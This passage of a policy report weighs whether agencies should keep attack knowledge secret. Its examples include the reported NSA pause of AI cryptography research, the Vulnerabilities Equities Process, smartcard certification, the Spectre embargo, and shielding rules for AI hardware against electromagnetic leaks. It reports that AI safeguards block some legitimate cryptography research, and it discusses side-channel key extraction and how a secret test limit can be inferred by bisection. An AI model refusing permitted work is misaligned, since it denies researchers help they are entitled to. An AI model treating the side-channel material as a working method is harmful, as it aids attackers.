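A Reuters story the same day went further. Its two anonymous sources said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reproduces it. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October, and Google's research came to a near standstill in November. The NSA was also considering three rules:

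- People in the AI industry would need a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant findings.

Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) says the NSA "directed" the companies to limit their research and that its legal authority to impose restrictions is unclear. The word "directed" matters because it suggests an order, which a court can strike down, rather than a request, which a company can decline.

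The clearance rule would change researchers' legal position most, because people with clearances sign agreements about what they may disclose. They would lose much of the freedom that protected Davida. The rule would also exclude most foreign employees. According to one of Reuters' sources, some non-American cryptographers could find their own work classified and be forbidden to read it.

The public had learned of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA advised owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In a press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency attributed the new threat to recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that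 officials said there was no immediate threat.

This advice was close to a sanitized requirement because it left out how the attack worked, but outsiders soon narrowed down the possibilities. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. On December 7 the New York Times identified elliptic curves, which include the widely used P-256, as an area of concern.

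On December 5, two of the companies, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, confirmed part of the story in a joint statement. They said that each company's researchers, working independently on tests of unreleased models, had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. These flaws are mathematical and do not extend to NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

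The statement does not mention a request to pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that the companies were not entirely comfortable with the restrictions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating the next day, when he said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

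In its December 8 statement about foreign spies, the NSA also responded to these reports, saying it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," according to The Straits Times. The agency could have asked for a pause in code-breaking research and still believe that it was not slowing technology as a whole. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (Nextgov) that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow this research.

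Critics doubt that a pause can work. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead, although a general lead in AI may not be the same as a lead in code-breaking.

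Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, adds that outside researchers catch the government's mistakes. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted communications while giving the government access to the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually abandoned the chip.

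Academics may lose more than the companies. On December 8 Anthropic announced a ban on using Claude to develop new methods of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems it relies on. The company expects its safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus model, but admits that they may block some legitimate work, including the design of new ciphers and research in number theory. The University of Michigan cryptographer Paul Grubbs reports that colleagues already had trouble getting AI models to help with ordinary research. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, fears that such limits could let the NSA stifle independent cryptography. That prediction is speculative, and the small share of sessions is weak evidence either way, because few of Claude's users are cryptographers.

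An AI model that refuses to help with attack research may prevent a discovery, whereas the 1981 review covered discoveries that researchers had already made and could publish over the NSA's objections. Free-speech law offers researchers little protection from such refusals because it restrains the government, not a company's terms of service. A researcher who wanted to sue the government would have to show that officials had coerced the company.

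### Mathematics and leaking signals

These events are an imperfect guide to what would happen if an AI company found a new way to read keys from a server's emissions. The NSA could tell everyone to replace the old encryption because NIST had already published replacements based on different mathematics. No comparable replacement exists for hardware that leaks keys through its emissions, and a warning specific enough to act on could show an attacker where to look.

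Software is also easier to replace than hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, but the change will take years elsewhere. According to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the government's national security systems have until 2035 to become quantum-resistant, although new purchases must comply from 2027. Owners of AI accelerators with a hardware leak might have to wait for a new generation of chips. Researchers would have to keep quiet for longer to protect them, which would give other people more time to find the same leak.

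Emanation attacks also pose a different risk to old secrets than broken encryption does. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to decrypt later, so new encryption can't protect what they have already collected. An eavesdropper who learns of a new emanation attack can use it on past activity only if someone recorded the signals at the time.

The NSA could reach much of the most advanced AI work in cryptography by talking to three American companies. Research on leaking signals is more scattered. Van Eck worked in the Netherlands and Kuhn in Britain, where an American request has little influence and an American secrecy order normally has no force. But foreign courts can be stricter than American ones. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded the High Court in London to block a paper on a weak chip in car keys. The researchers published it two years later with one sentence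 removed. That attack exploited a poor cipher rather than a side channel, and the request came from a manufacturer.

There is no public record of a government delaying a paper on side channels in AI hardware. The known delays gave manufacturers time to respond. For example, Kalyanapu and colleagues began telling Intel about GATEBLEED in 2023, two years before their paper appeared. But a researcher who agreed to a confidential request might never mention it, and the AI companies' pause in cryptography stayed out of the news for weeks.

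## How agencies release attack knowledge, openly or to a limited group

An agency that discovers an attack itself has to decide whom to tell, but it doesn't need to ask anyone else to keep quiet. In January 2020 the NSA publicly announced that it had found a serious flaw in the cryptographic software of Windows 10 and had reported it to Microsoft, which issued a fix. The Atlantic Council's *Loomis and Scott in Lawfare* (2021) called the announcement unusual and said the flaw would have let attackers read encrypted web traffic or disguise malicious programs as Microsoft's own.

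Several arrangements fall between a public announcement and complete secrecy:

| Arrangement | Who gets the knowledge | Who decides | What the public can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | The manufacturer, then everyone | A board of US agencies | How many flaws the agencies disclosed in a year | Agencies keep a flaw that a rival also finds |
| Smartcard certification | Chipmakers, test laboratories and certifiers | Certifiers, after talks with the other two | The scoring rules and the certificate | Every laboratory misses the same attack |
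| Coordinated disclosure | Companies that can make a fix | The finder and the manufacturer | The full details, once the secrecy ends | Organizations outside the group have no fix ready |
| Cleared briefing | A few company employees | The agency that holds the information | Almost nothing | The employees cannot pass on what they heard |
| Sanitized requirement | Everyone gets the rule, but not the reason | The agency that classified the reason | Whether a building meets the rule | The rule is too weak, or gives the attack away |

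### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Suppose the NSA finds an unknown flaw in a chip that administrators use to control servers remotely. The agency could use the flaw to break into foreign data centers, but foreign spies could use it against American ones. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to keep such a flaw secret or tell the manufacturer. "Equities" means the agencies' competing interests.

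The White House published the current charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017. Ten departments and agencies sit on the board that reviews whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it secret: the CIA, ODNI, the White House budget office, and the Departments of Defense, Justice, State, the Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce. The NSA is part of the Defense Department's delegation and also runs the process's secretariat. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so it can in principle have some influence on the decision.

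Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps in the original 2010 charter, which the 2017 version largely follows. The agency that found the flaw submits it with a recommendation. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to say whether the decision would affect their work. If they can't agree, the board votes. After a decision to disclose, the submitting agency has seven business days to tell the manufacturer. The board reconsiders each withheld flaw every year, or sooner if it learns that someone else is exploiting it.

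The 2017 charter groups the board's criteria under four headings. The defensive criteria include how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether anyone can fix it. The other three cover the flaw's value for intelligence, police and military operations, the harm to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw came out, and the effect on relations with other countries. The charter favors disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The board has no formula for weighing these criteria. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge how much risk a flaw poses, because it cannot see where other companies have used its code.

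In fiscal year 2023, the latest year with published figures, agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had kept secret in earlier years. The intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 flaws manufacturers later patched, although the law, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, requires the director to report the number known to have been patched.

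The figures do not include how many flaws the board kept secret. Officials have previously said that the board discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If the 29 new disclosures were 90% of that year's new submissions, the board kept about three secret. But some flaws never reach the board, because agencies don't have to submit a flaw bought under a nondisclosure agreement or one supplied by a foreign government under a similar understanding. Agencies must report the number of these exclusions to others in the government, but the public does not see it.

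Almost all of this is policy, which a president can change without Congress. "This is policy not law," a critic named Wilson warned in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). Agencies have also ignored the policy. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA reviewed its flaws, and did so internally. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Daniel argue that the process has to change because AI is finding so many more flaws.

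### Would a leaking chip qualify?

The charter covers "newly discovered and not publicly known" vulnerabilities in information systems, and its definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses in hardware design. If the NSA found that a particular accelerator's power supply leaked the bits of an encryption key, the agency would find it hard to argue that this was not a vulnerability.

Most of what the agencies know about emanations would be easier to exclude from the process. The charter defines "newly discovered" as discovered after February 16, 2010, so agencies may submit older findings but don't have to. It also excludes the discovery that a device has no security features by design, and most accelerators have little or no designed protection against antennas. An agency that builds a better receiver, or finds a way to recover keys from fewer traces, has improved its own methods without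 finding a flaw in anyone's product. No public record shows that a physical side channel has ever gone through the process.

Even if one did, the criteria would weigh against disclosure. An essay in Lawfare argues that telling a manufacturer about a flaw does net harm if nobody deploys a patch, because the government loses a source of intelligence and the public gains nothing. A manufacturer can't patch the physical layout of an accelerator that is already in a server. This argument is weaker for emanations than it looks, because the data center's owner can add a shield or filter without the chipmaker's help.

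The charter lets the board distribute advice on protection without disclosing the vulnerability, so the board could approve a sanitized requirement for shielding. It can also limit how agencies use a flaw, or inform allied governments at a classified level. The published figures do not show how often the board has chosen any of these options.

The older policy, which the U.S. government (2015) released in redacted form after a lawsuit, also required agencies, before the review began, to classify or restrict the flaws that companies and allies reported to them. A chipmaker that reported a leak to the government might therefore have learned little about what happened to its report.

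### How Europe certifies smartcards

Makers of bank cards and passport chips have had to protect their products against power and electromagnetic analysis since the late 1990s. A thief who has a card can open it and measure it for months. Buyers such as banks want proof that the chip will resist these attacks, but a full public description of the best attacks would also help thieves.

Under the European scheme, a chipmaker hires an approved laboratory to attack its product, and a certification body reviews the work and issues a certificate. An expert group of chipmakers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies compiles the attacks that a laboratory must consider. The public document, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, only outlines each attack and refers readers to the certification bodies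 for details. An earlier international version of the rules for scoring attacks, by Common Criteria (2013), lists government agencies among its contributors, including France's ANSSI. Officials with restricted knowledge have therefore had a way to improve the tests without publishing what they know.

Such a scheme can also publish its document on attack methods. PSA Certified (2025), an industry program for certifying chips, does this and scores attacks by similar factors.

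Laboratories use ENISA's scoring rules to measure how hard an attack is. They award points for what the first attacker needs to develop the attack (identification) and, separately, for what someone else needs to repeat it on another card with written instructions (exploitation). The points cover time, skill, knowledge of the design, number of cards and equipment. Equipment costing up to €10,000 counts as standard, equipment costing between €10,000 and €200,000 as specialized, and anything above that as bespoke.

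Suppose a laboratory recovers a card's key from its radio signal. An expert needs three weeks, some design documents that the chipmaker shares under a nondisclosure agreement, and an electromagnetic measuring station, which the rules class as specialized equipment. A moderately skilled person with the expert's instructions could repeat the attack in a few days. The chipmaker then adds countermeasures, so that developing the attack and repeating it each take more than a month, and the expert also needs more closely held design details.

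| Factor | First design: identification + exploitation | Improved design: identification + exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 + 4 | 5 + 8 |
| Skill | 5 + 2 | 5 + 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | 2 + 0 | 4 + 0 |
| Number of cards (fewer than ten) | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Total | 23 | 31 |

A product resists attackers with "high" potential only if the attack scores at least 31. The first design therefore fails at that level, and the improved one just passes, provided the laboratory finds no easier attack. The bank can read the certificate, a public report and the scoring rules, but not the laboratory's full report, so it never learns which attack scored 31 or how the laboratory carried it out.

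Four of the improved card's points come from the secrecy of its design. If the design documents appeared online, the score would fall to 27 and the chip would no longer qualify. ENISA's rules give up to nine points for design knowledge that only a few individuals hold. A certificate therefore depends partly on how secure the chipmaker's sites are, and the scheme includes audits of them.

Scores can also fall as tools improve. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, lists AI agents as a new topic in a presentation on rating the time software attacks take. If an AI agent cut the expert's work on the improved card from over a month to under a month, the score would drop to 29.

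The scheme can fail when every laboratory overlooks the same attack. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab extracted a secret key from a popular security key by measuring the electromagnetic field of its Infineon chip for a few minutes, with equipment costing about €11,000. Roche, who had no access to the restricted list, found the flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software, where it had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 top-level evaluations. Closed evaluation probably stops many attacks, since manufacturers fix failing chips before selling them, but outsiders can't count how many.

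A similar scheme could work for AI hardware. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which applies the same method to larger equipment, is a better starting point than the smartcard rules. It also scores the attacker's window of opportunity, which matters for a server that a spy can approach only briefly.

The scheme would be harder to run for AI accelerators. Laboratories need people who understand how a chip is made and how it fails, as an international guide by Common Criteria (2006) sets out for smartcards, and few of them have worked on these chips. The smartcard scale also treats all equipment costing more than €200,000 alike, while RAND's Security Level 5 assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion, so a chip could score 31 and still leak information to an intelligence service.

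### The months before Spectre and Meltdown

Both methods so far depend on a government or a formal scheme, but researchers who find a flaw often arrange its release themselves. In coordinated disclosure, they tell the manufacturer privately, and everyone agrees to an embargo, which means staying silent until a set date.

In June 2017 Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, warned Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown. When a processor works ahead on instructions it turns out not to need, the discarded work still leaves traces in its fast memory. An attacker can detect those traces by timing memory accesses and use them to work out protected data, such as another program's passwords. Other researchers, including Paul Kocher, soon found the same flaws independently.

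The companies planned to disclose the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws on January 9, 2018. By then, the group that knew about them included the chipmakers, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and some Linux developers. The choice made sense because these organizations could protect the most computers. Google normally publishes after 90 days but waited about seven months because the fixes required changes to processors' built-in code and to every major operating system.

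Many others learned of the flaws when the public did. Smaller cloud companies only then began work that their largest competitors had started months earlier. The Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team heard about the flaws from news reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told Chinese companies, including Lenovo, before it told the US government. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said the NSA had not known about the flaws either. A federally funded coordination center in Pittsburgh, which also had no advance notice, first advised people to replace their processors, then withdrew the advice.

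The embargo also ended early because the fix pointed to the flaw. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through an awkward change that separated programs' memory from the operating system's and slowed computers. On December 26 an AMD engineer wrote that AMD's chips didn't need it, and gave a short technical reason. The Register, a technology news site, published a story on January 2. The next day, shortly before the official announcement, a researcher in Amsterdam reported reading protected memory, having worked out the attack without the unpublished papers.

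Spectre and Meltdown are side-channel attacks carried out in software, so a few large companies could deliver most of the protection as updates. If an accelerator leaked keys through radio emissions, Nvidia could change its next chip, but each data center would have to shield the chips it already owned. Hundreds of operators, builders and filter suppliers would need to know about the leak, and an embargo among that many companies would probably not last the seven months that the Spectre and Meltdown embargo did.

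The government's clearinghouse for software flaws was operating under the name Gold Eagle by July 2026, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the clearinghouse could help organizations decide what to patch first.

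### Briefings for cleared staff

In a cleared briefing, officials share classified details of a threat with company employees who hold a clearance or receive a temporary one. In April 2013 the FBI granted temporary clearances to scores of executives from American banks whose websites had been under attack for months. It brought them to more than 40 of its offices for a classified video conference on who was responsible.

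Briefing a limited group is fast, and the agency can include details it would never publish. It works best when the listener has to make one decision, such as whether to spend more on security, because an executive can approve a larger budget without explaining why. It works badly when dozens of uncleared engineers have to build something. The agency alone decides whom to invite, so a small AI developer may never learn that its larger competitors have received a warning. Few people are in a position to notice errors in the briefing.

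One American program avoided the engineering problem by having cleared companies do the work. Starting in 2013, the Department of Homeland Security gave approved internet providers classified lists of malicious internet addresses and other warning signs. The providers used the lists in secure facilities to filter their customers' traffic, so a power company could buy this protection without seeing the lists. A cleared engineering firm could similarly install filters in an AI data center without disclosing the reasons for them. But the filters would be on the owner's premises, where anyone with a signal generator could measure which frequencies they blocked.

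Intelligence agencies also often write reports for two audiences. An analyst may put the sensitive details at the top of a report and a version for wider release below a marked line, called the "tear line." Readers of the lower part might learn that a certain type of cable needs a filter, but not who attacked such a cable or how the agency found out. A sanitized requirement in a published standard applies the same idea.

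### Designing a sanitized requirement

An agency can help publish a defence without revealing the attack it stops. IBM and the NSA did this with the tables in the Data Encryption Standard, which protected users against an attack the users didn't know about. For leaking signals, secret knowledge could be the basis for a limit on what a server may emit, a shielding figure for a building, or a test that equipment must pass.

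An agency can release an emission limit for manufacturers or a shielding figure for builders to meet. With a pass/fail test, a cleared laboratory can keep the limit secret and tell the manufacturer only the result.

Published shielding figures can reveal the agency's secret, which is how S (the signal at one meter compared with the weakest signal an attacker can use) changes with frequency. If the agency publishes a separate figure for each frequency band and assumes a fence at 100 meters, a reader can add back the 40 decibels lost over that distance and recover S for every band.

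The table shows an invented example. The agency believes that AI servers leak a usable signal mainly between 1 and 2 gigahertz.

| Frequency band | Shielding the agency thinks necessary | Two-step rule | Flat rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100 megahertz | 35 dB | 50 dB | 80 dB |
| 100 megahertz–1 gigahertz | 45 dB | 50 dB | 80 dB |
| 1–2 gigahertz | 80 dB | 80 dB | 80 dB |
| 2–10 gigahertz | 50 dB | 80 dB | 80 dB |

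If the agency published its own estimates, a foreign engineer would know to search a band only one gigahertz wide. The engineer would also learn that the useful signal there is 30 decibels stronger than in any other band, so an attack needs about a thousandth as many traces. Under the flat rule, the engineer would have to search almost ten gigahertz, but the owner must buy 80 decibels of shielding at every frequency. The two-step rule leaves nine gigahertz to search and costs the owner less at low frequencies.

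An agency can also disguise the classified reason for a rule by choosing a requirement that has an ordinary explanation. Many shielding specifications require less attenuation at low frequencies because of the physics of metal walls, so a lower requirement there would not attract attention, while a higher requirement in one narrow band would. Round figures that manufacturers already offer, such as 60 or 100 decibels, reveal less than an unusual figure such as 73.

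A limit stricter than public research justifies can also reveal that an agency has secret attack knowledge. If published experiments support 40 decibels and the standard requires 80, foreign services will wonder whether the agency knows of an attack that the public doesn't. The agency can reduce this risk by asking outside engineers to propose a figure with a generous safety margin, and objecting only if the figure is too low. An objection would still reveal something, but much less than a limit the agency set itself.

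Operating rules can reveal attack knowledge in the same way. Suppose a standard required companies to change an encryption key every six minutes. At 1,000 traces per second, an eavesdropper would collect at most 360,000 traces per key. A reader could infer that the agency knew of an attack that needs only slightly more traces. A round interval such as an hour or a day would reveal less, but even an hour would give the eavesdropper ten times as many traces per key.

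Keeping a pass/fail limit secret hides it from casual readers, but a manufacturer can discover it by repeated testing. Suppose the limit for one band is a whole number of decibels between 0 and 100. The manufacturer submits a cabinet with 50 decibels of shielding. If it passes, the limit is 50 or lower, and the next cabinet has 25. Each result halves the range, so seven tests are enough to find the exact figure. Withholding the name of the band that failed does not prevent this, because the manufacturer can shield every other band heavily and vary one at a time. For the four bands in the table, that takes at most 28 tests. A laboratory could limit how often a company resubmits a product, but this would also slow honest repairs.

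Revisions can also reveal what an agency knows. If an agency learned of a new attack and tightened the limit on one band the next month, anyone could find the change by comparing the two editions. The agency could hide the reason better by revising on a fixed schedule and changing several limits together, but data centers would then be exposed to the new attack until the next edition.

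## Whether classified knowledge should shape published standards

Even a well-designed sanitized requirement can reveal some of the classified knowledge behind it, so an agency has to decide whether the protection is worth the risk. One view is that hostile intelligence services already know most of what a shielding rule could reveal, so withholding the rule mainly hurts the companies that need it. The opposing view is that agencies should use their knowledge only to protect a few sensitive sites, because a public rule can also alert people who don't yet know that the leak exists.

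### The case for publishing

The argument for putting classified knowledge into public standards has four premises:

1. Intelligence agencies know about leaks that open research has not found.
2. Hostile services know about many of the same leaks.
3. Most AI companies build from public standards.
4. A standard can state the protection without describing the attack.

If all four hold, a published rule protects companies and tells hostile services little that is new to them.

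History suggests that agencies are often ahead of published research. Bell's engineers read leaking signals 42 years before van Eck's paper, and IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis long before mathematicians published it. But this lead may not extend to AI accelerators, which are recent and change every year or two. AI companies found the encryption weaknesses that alarmed the NSA in December 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new. It may not have been new to everyone. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew.

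An intelligence agency can be useful even if it hasn't tested the latest Nvidia chip. It probably knows more than any university about sensitive receivers, hidden antennas and how close foreign spies have come to American buildings, and that knowledge applies to every chip.

The Soviet limits of 1954 and the metal grid in the Moscow embassy suggest that at least one hostile service discovered some leaks on its own. A service that could read a teletypewriter can't necessarily read a key from a modern accelerator, and what Russia knows is a poor guide to what a smaller country knows. But AI companies worry most about the largest services, which can buy the same accelerators and measure them for years.

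AI companies rely on public texts to protect against leaking signals. The SL5 Task Force built its draft from such texts and attributes some of its uncertainty to "limited access to relevant information." A large company might get around this lack of access by hiring former officials. The draft's acknowledgments include Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director. But secrecy agreements still bind people after they leave the government, so a former official can't just write the missing emission limits into a draft.

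Companies may also ignore a rule that comes without a reason, though they don't always. In December 2026, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and five others backed the government's call for new encryption on the day it came out, although the NSA had not specified which systems had the problem, according to Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the eight knew more than the public did. Cloudflare's chief executive said the company had been briefed, and Anthropic and OpenAI said three days later that their own researchers had found weaknesses in widely used encryption.

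The same episode tested whether an agency can state a protection without revealing the attack. The tables in the Data Encryption Standard did so for years, but the NSA's December guidance did less well. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes the passage that caused the trouble, which told operators to look for algorithms outside the agency's approved lists, with examples that included elliptic curves "other than P-384 or P-521." Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the guidance did not say anyone had broken or weakened these algorithms. On the same day Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the wording that 256-bit curves, such as P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Bruce Schneier later wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently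 from most people.

Valsorda had worked out the likely target but not the attack. Someone who wants to break P-256 still has to find new mathematics, perhaps with the help of a very capable AI model. Getting from target to attack may be much easier with leaking signals, because an engineer who knows the chip and the frequency can buy the chip and start recording traces. A rule on leaking signals therefore has to be vaguer than a rule on encryption to be equally safe.

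### The case for secrecy

The argument for keeping the knowledge to a few sensitive sites also has four premises:

1. Publication teaches new attackers.
2. Few sites face anyone who could use these attacks.
3. Publication costs the agencies some of their own intelligence.
4. The public cannot check a rule whose reason is secret.

If these hold, agencies should advise the few sites privately and let open research set the public rules.

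Wyden and Brown want the government to release more, but their letter, published by Senator Wyden's office, supports the worry about new attackers. They write that academic rediscoveries have put some of these methods within reach of "criminals, surveillance mercenaries, and private investigators." A shielding rule contains much less than an academic paper, and a criminal who reads "80 decibels" still doesn't know how to carry out an attack. The danger is greatest for sites that never install the shielding, because they are worse off than before if a rule does help someone find the leak.

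A government can't count on every owner to act, either. In the memo attached to the letter, the Congressional Research Service found no federal law that deals comprehensively with leaking signals, even in consumer goods. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes used its power over unfair or deceptive business practices to make companies encrypt customers' data. That power could help in some cases, but it would do little where a company's most valuable secret is its own model.

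The claim that few sites face such attackers is well supported. According to the memo, ordinary hacking usually works well enough, and the experts who told RAND that shielding was essential had only the most capable states in mind. Whitehouse likewise expected the new weakness in encryption to remain "the domain of national security" and out of criminals' reach. However, a spy doesn't have to attack the best-protected site, because the same research ideas or keys may be on computers at a smaller office, a contractor or a rented data center. Agencies could brief those companies too, but the number of sites to brief would then grow quickly.

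If a published rule leads foreign laboratories to shield their servers, the NSA may lose sources that took years to develop. Supporters of publication can reply that the most important foreign sites probably already have shielding, designed by services that know about these leaks. The NSA would then lose access mainly to less important targets, though outsiders can't confirm this.

An agency's interest in its own sources also differs from the public's interest in security. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a follow-up to an article by the law professor Peter Swire, draws a similar distinction for companies. A company may keep something secret because secrecy makes everyone safer, or because it wants to beat its competitors. An agency that hides a leak so it can keep using it resembles a company with the second motive. For this reason, Soghoian wants people outside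 the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions. The agencies also have a principled reply. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if other people rarely find the same flaws and the flaws last a long time, even a process run in good faith would seldom disclose them.

Dual_EC_DRBG is the usual example of the danger of rules that the public can't check. The December guidance caused a more ordinary harm, confusion. Garrett writes that some people took it to mean that all cryptography was broken, others that everything was fine, and others that it depended. NIST's statement the next day named no algorithms. Soghoian feared that panic would push companies into a rushed upgrade, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026)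 saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly.

A shielding rule would be less confusing because it could specify a number of decibels, and a laboratory could measure the result. Cleared outsiders could also review the reason for that number, as laboratories and chipmakers do with the restricted attack list in the European smartcard scheme. If an agency publishes nothing because it thinks the danger is small, the public can't check that judgment either.

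### Swire's account of when disclosure helps

Computer experts say there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warns that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain when each is right. He distinguished four cases, based on how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
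|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers a little | Public domain: disclosure makes little difference | Open source: disclose |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: weigh one effect against the other |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. If soldiers hide a pit in front of a base, the first attackers fall in, but the next ones walk around it. The pit also fails if the attackers can practice on an identical base beforehand. Swire used "uniqueness" to mean how much a defense differs from others an attacker has been able to test. Mass-market software has little uniqueness, because attackers can buy a copy and try thousands of attacks on it without anyone noticing.

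Chipmakers also sell the same model of AI accelerator to many customers, and according to IAPS, the largest AI developers use clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. A foreign service that obtains one can take off the cover, run known data through it and search every frequency for a leak. So an agency that keeps a particular chip's leak secret is relying on others not to look for it.

A building is different because the route of a power cable, the weak point in a wall and the distance to the nearest rented office are specific to one site, and a spy who tests them risks getting caught. Swire's account supports secrecy for such details, and also for a receiver that an agency has developed, since nobody else can buy one.

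Protecting a few sensitive sites may not be enough. There may be few places worth a foreign service's full effort, but an attacker can study the chip anywhere and then needs to approach the protected building only once. A design change that reduces the leak has to come from the chipmaker, which would normally build it into every chip of that model. The SL5 draft warns that such features take years to develop and that customers have to ask for them while the chip is still being designed.

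Swire thought secrecy suited armies because they can identify their own people and order them to improve their defenses. Disclosure is better when there are many independent users, no way to reach only the friendly ones and nobody in charge. AI data centers fall between these cases. The NSA can identify the leading American developers and talk to them privately, but it can't give orders to all their builders, cloud providers and suppliers. IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centers outside the West, where American clearances and inspections are harder to arrange.

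Swire also argued that computer security and physical security are not fundamentally different. Aitel (2004), a security specialist, disagreed in a mailing list reply, objecting that people notice when someone steals a chair but may never know that someone has hacked them. His point applies even more strongly to eavesdropping with an antenna, because passive listening changes nothing on the victim's machines. If a hostile service learns of a side-channel leak and starts using it, the agency that kept the leak secret may have no sign that this has happened.

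### How often others find the same flaw

The value of keeping an attack secret depends heavily on rediscovery, which is when someone else finds the same attack independently. There is no public estimate of how often this happens with side-channel attacks. The best-known figures are from 2017 and concern software.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a collection of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's maker. CyberScoop reported that outsiders had found about 5.7% of a given stockpile after one year and 40% after 14 years. The flaws lasted about seven years on average.

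A critic on the security blog hboeck accepted RAND's estimate of how long the 207 flaws lasted, but not its rate of rediscovery. RAND would have needed to see every other group's secret flaws to measure that rate. If a foreign service finds a flaw and quietly uses it, the discovery doesn't appear in public records, so the true rate could be higher.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often at least two parties reported the same flaw to a software maker. Across more than 2,600 flaws, the overall rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android operating system. A 2005 study by Andy Ozment found a rate of just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins.

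These are the corrected figures, from October 2017. In the July version, Herr and colleagues counted some automatic reports and some repeat reports from the same person as rediscoveries. They also suggested that rediscovery of American secrets might explain up to a third of the zero-days found in use each year, but they left this out of the corrected version.

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat reports came within a month of the first report. One likely reason is that makers fix flaws once they know about them, which leaves little time for anyone else to find them. Others have much longer to find a flaw that an agency keeps secret.

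The rate could be lower for leaking signals than for software, because far fewer people own a good receiver than a laptop. It could also be higher now, because AI models can search traces for patterns and have sped up many kinds of research. The old figures are therefore only a rough starting point.

### A worked example

Swire ranked the effects of disclosure as high or low. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the model "semi-mathematical" because it contained no numbers. The invented numbers here make it easier to see which facts matter most.

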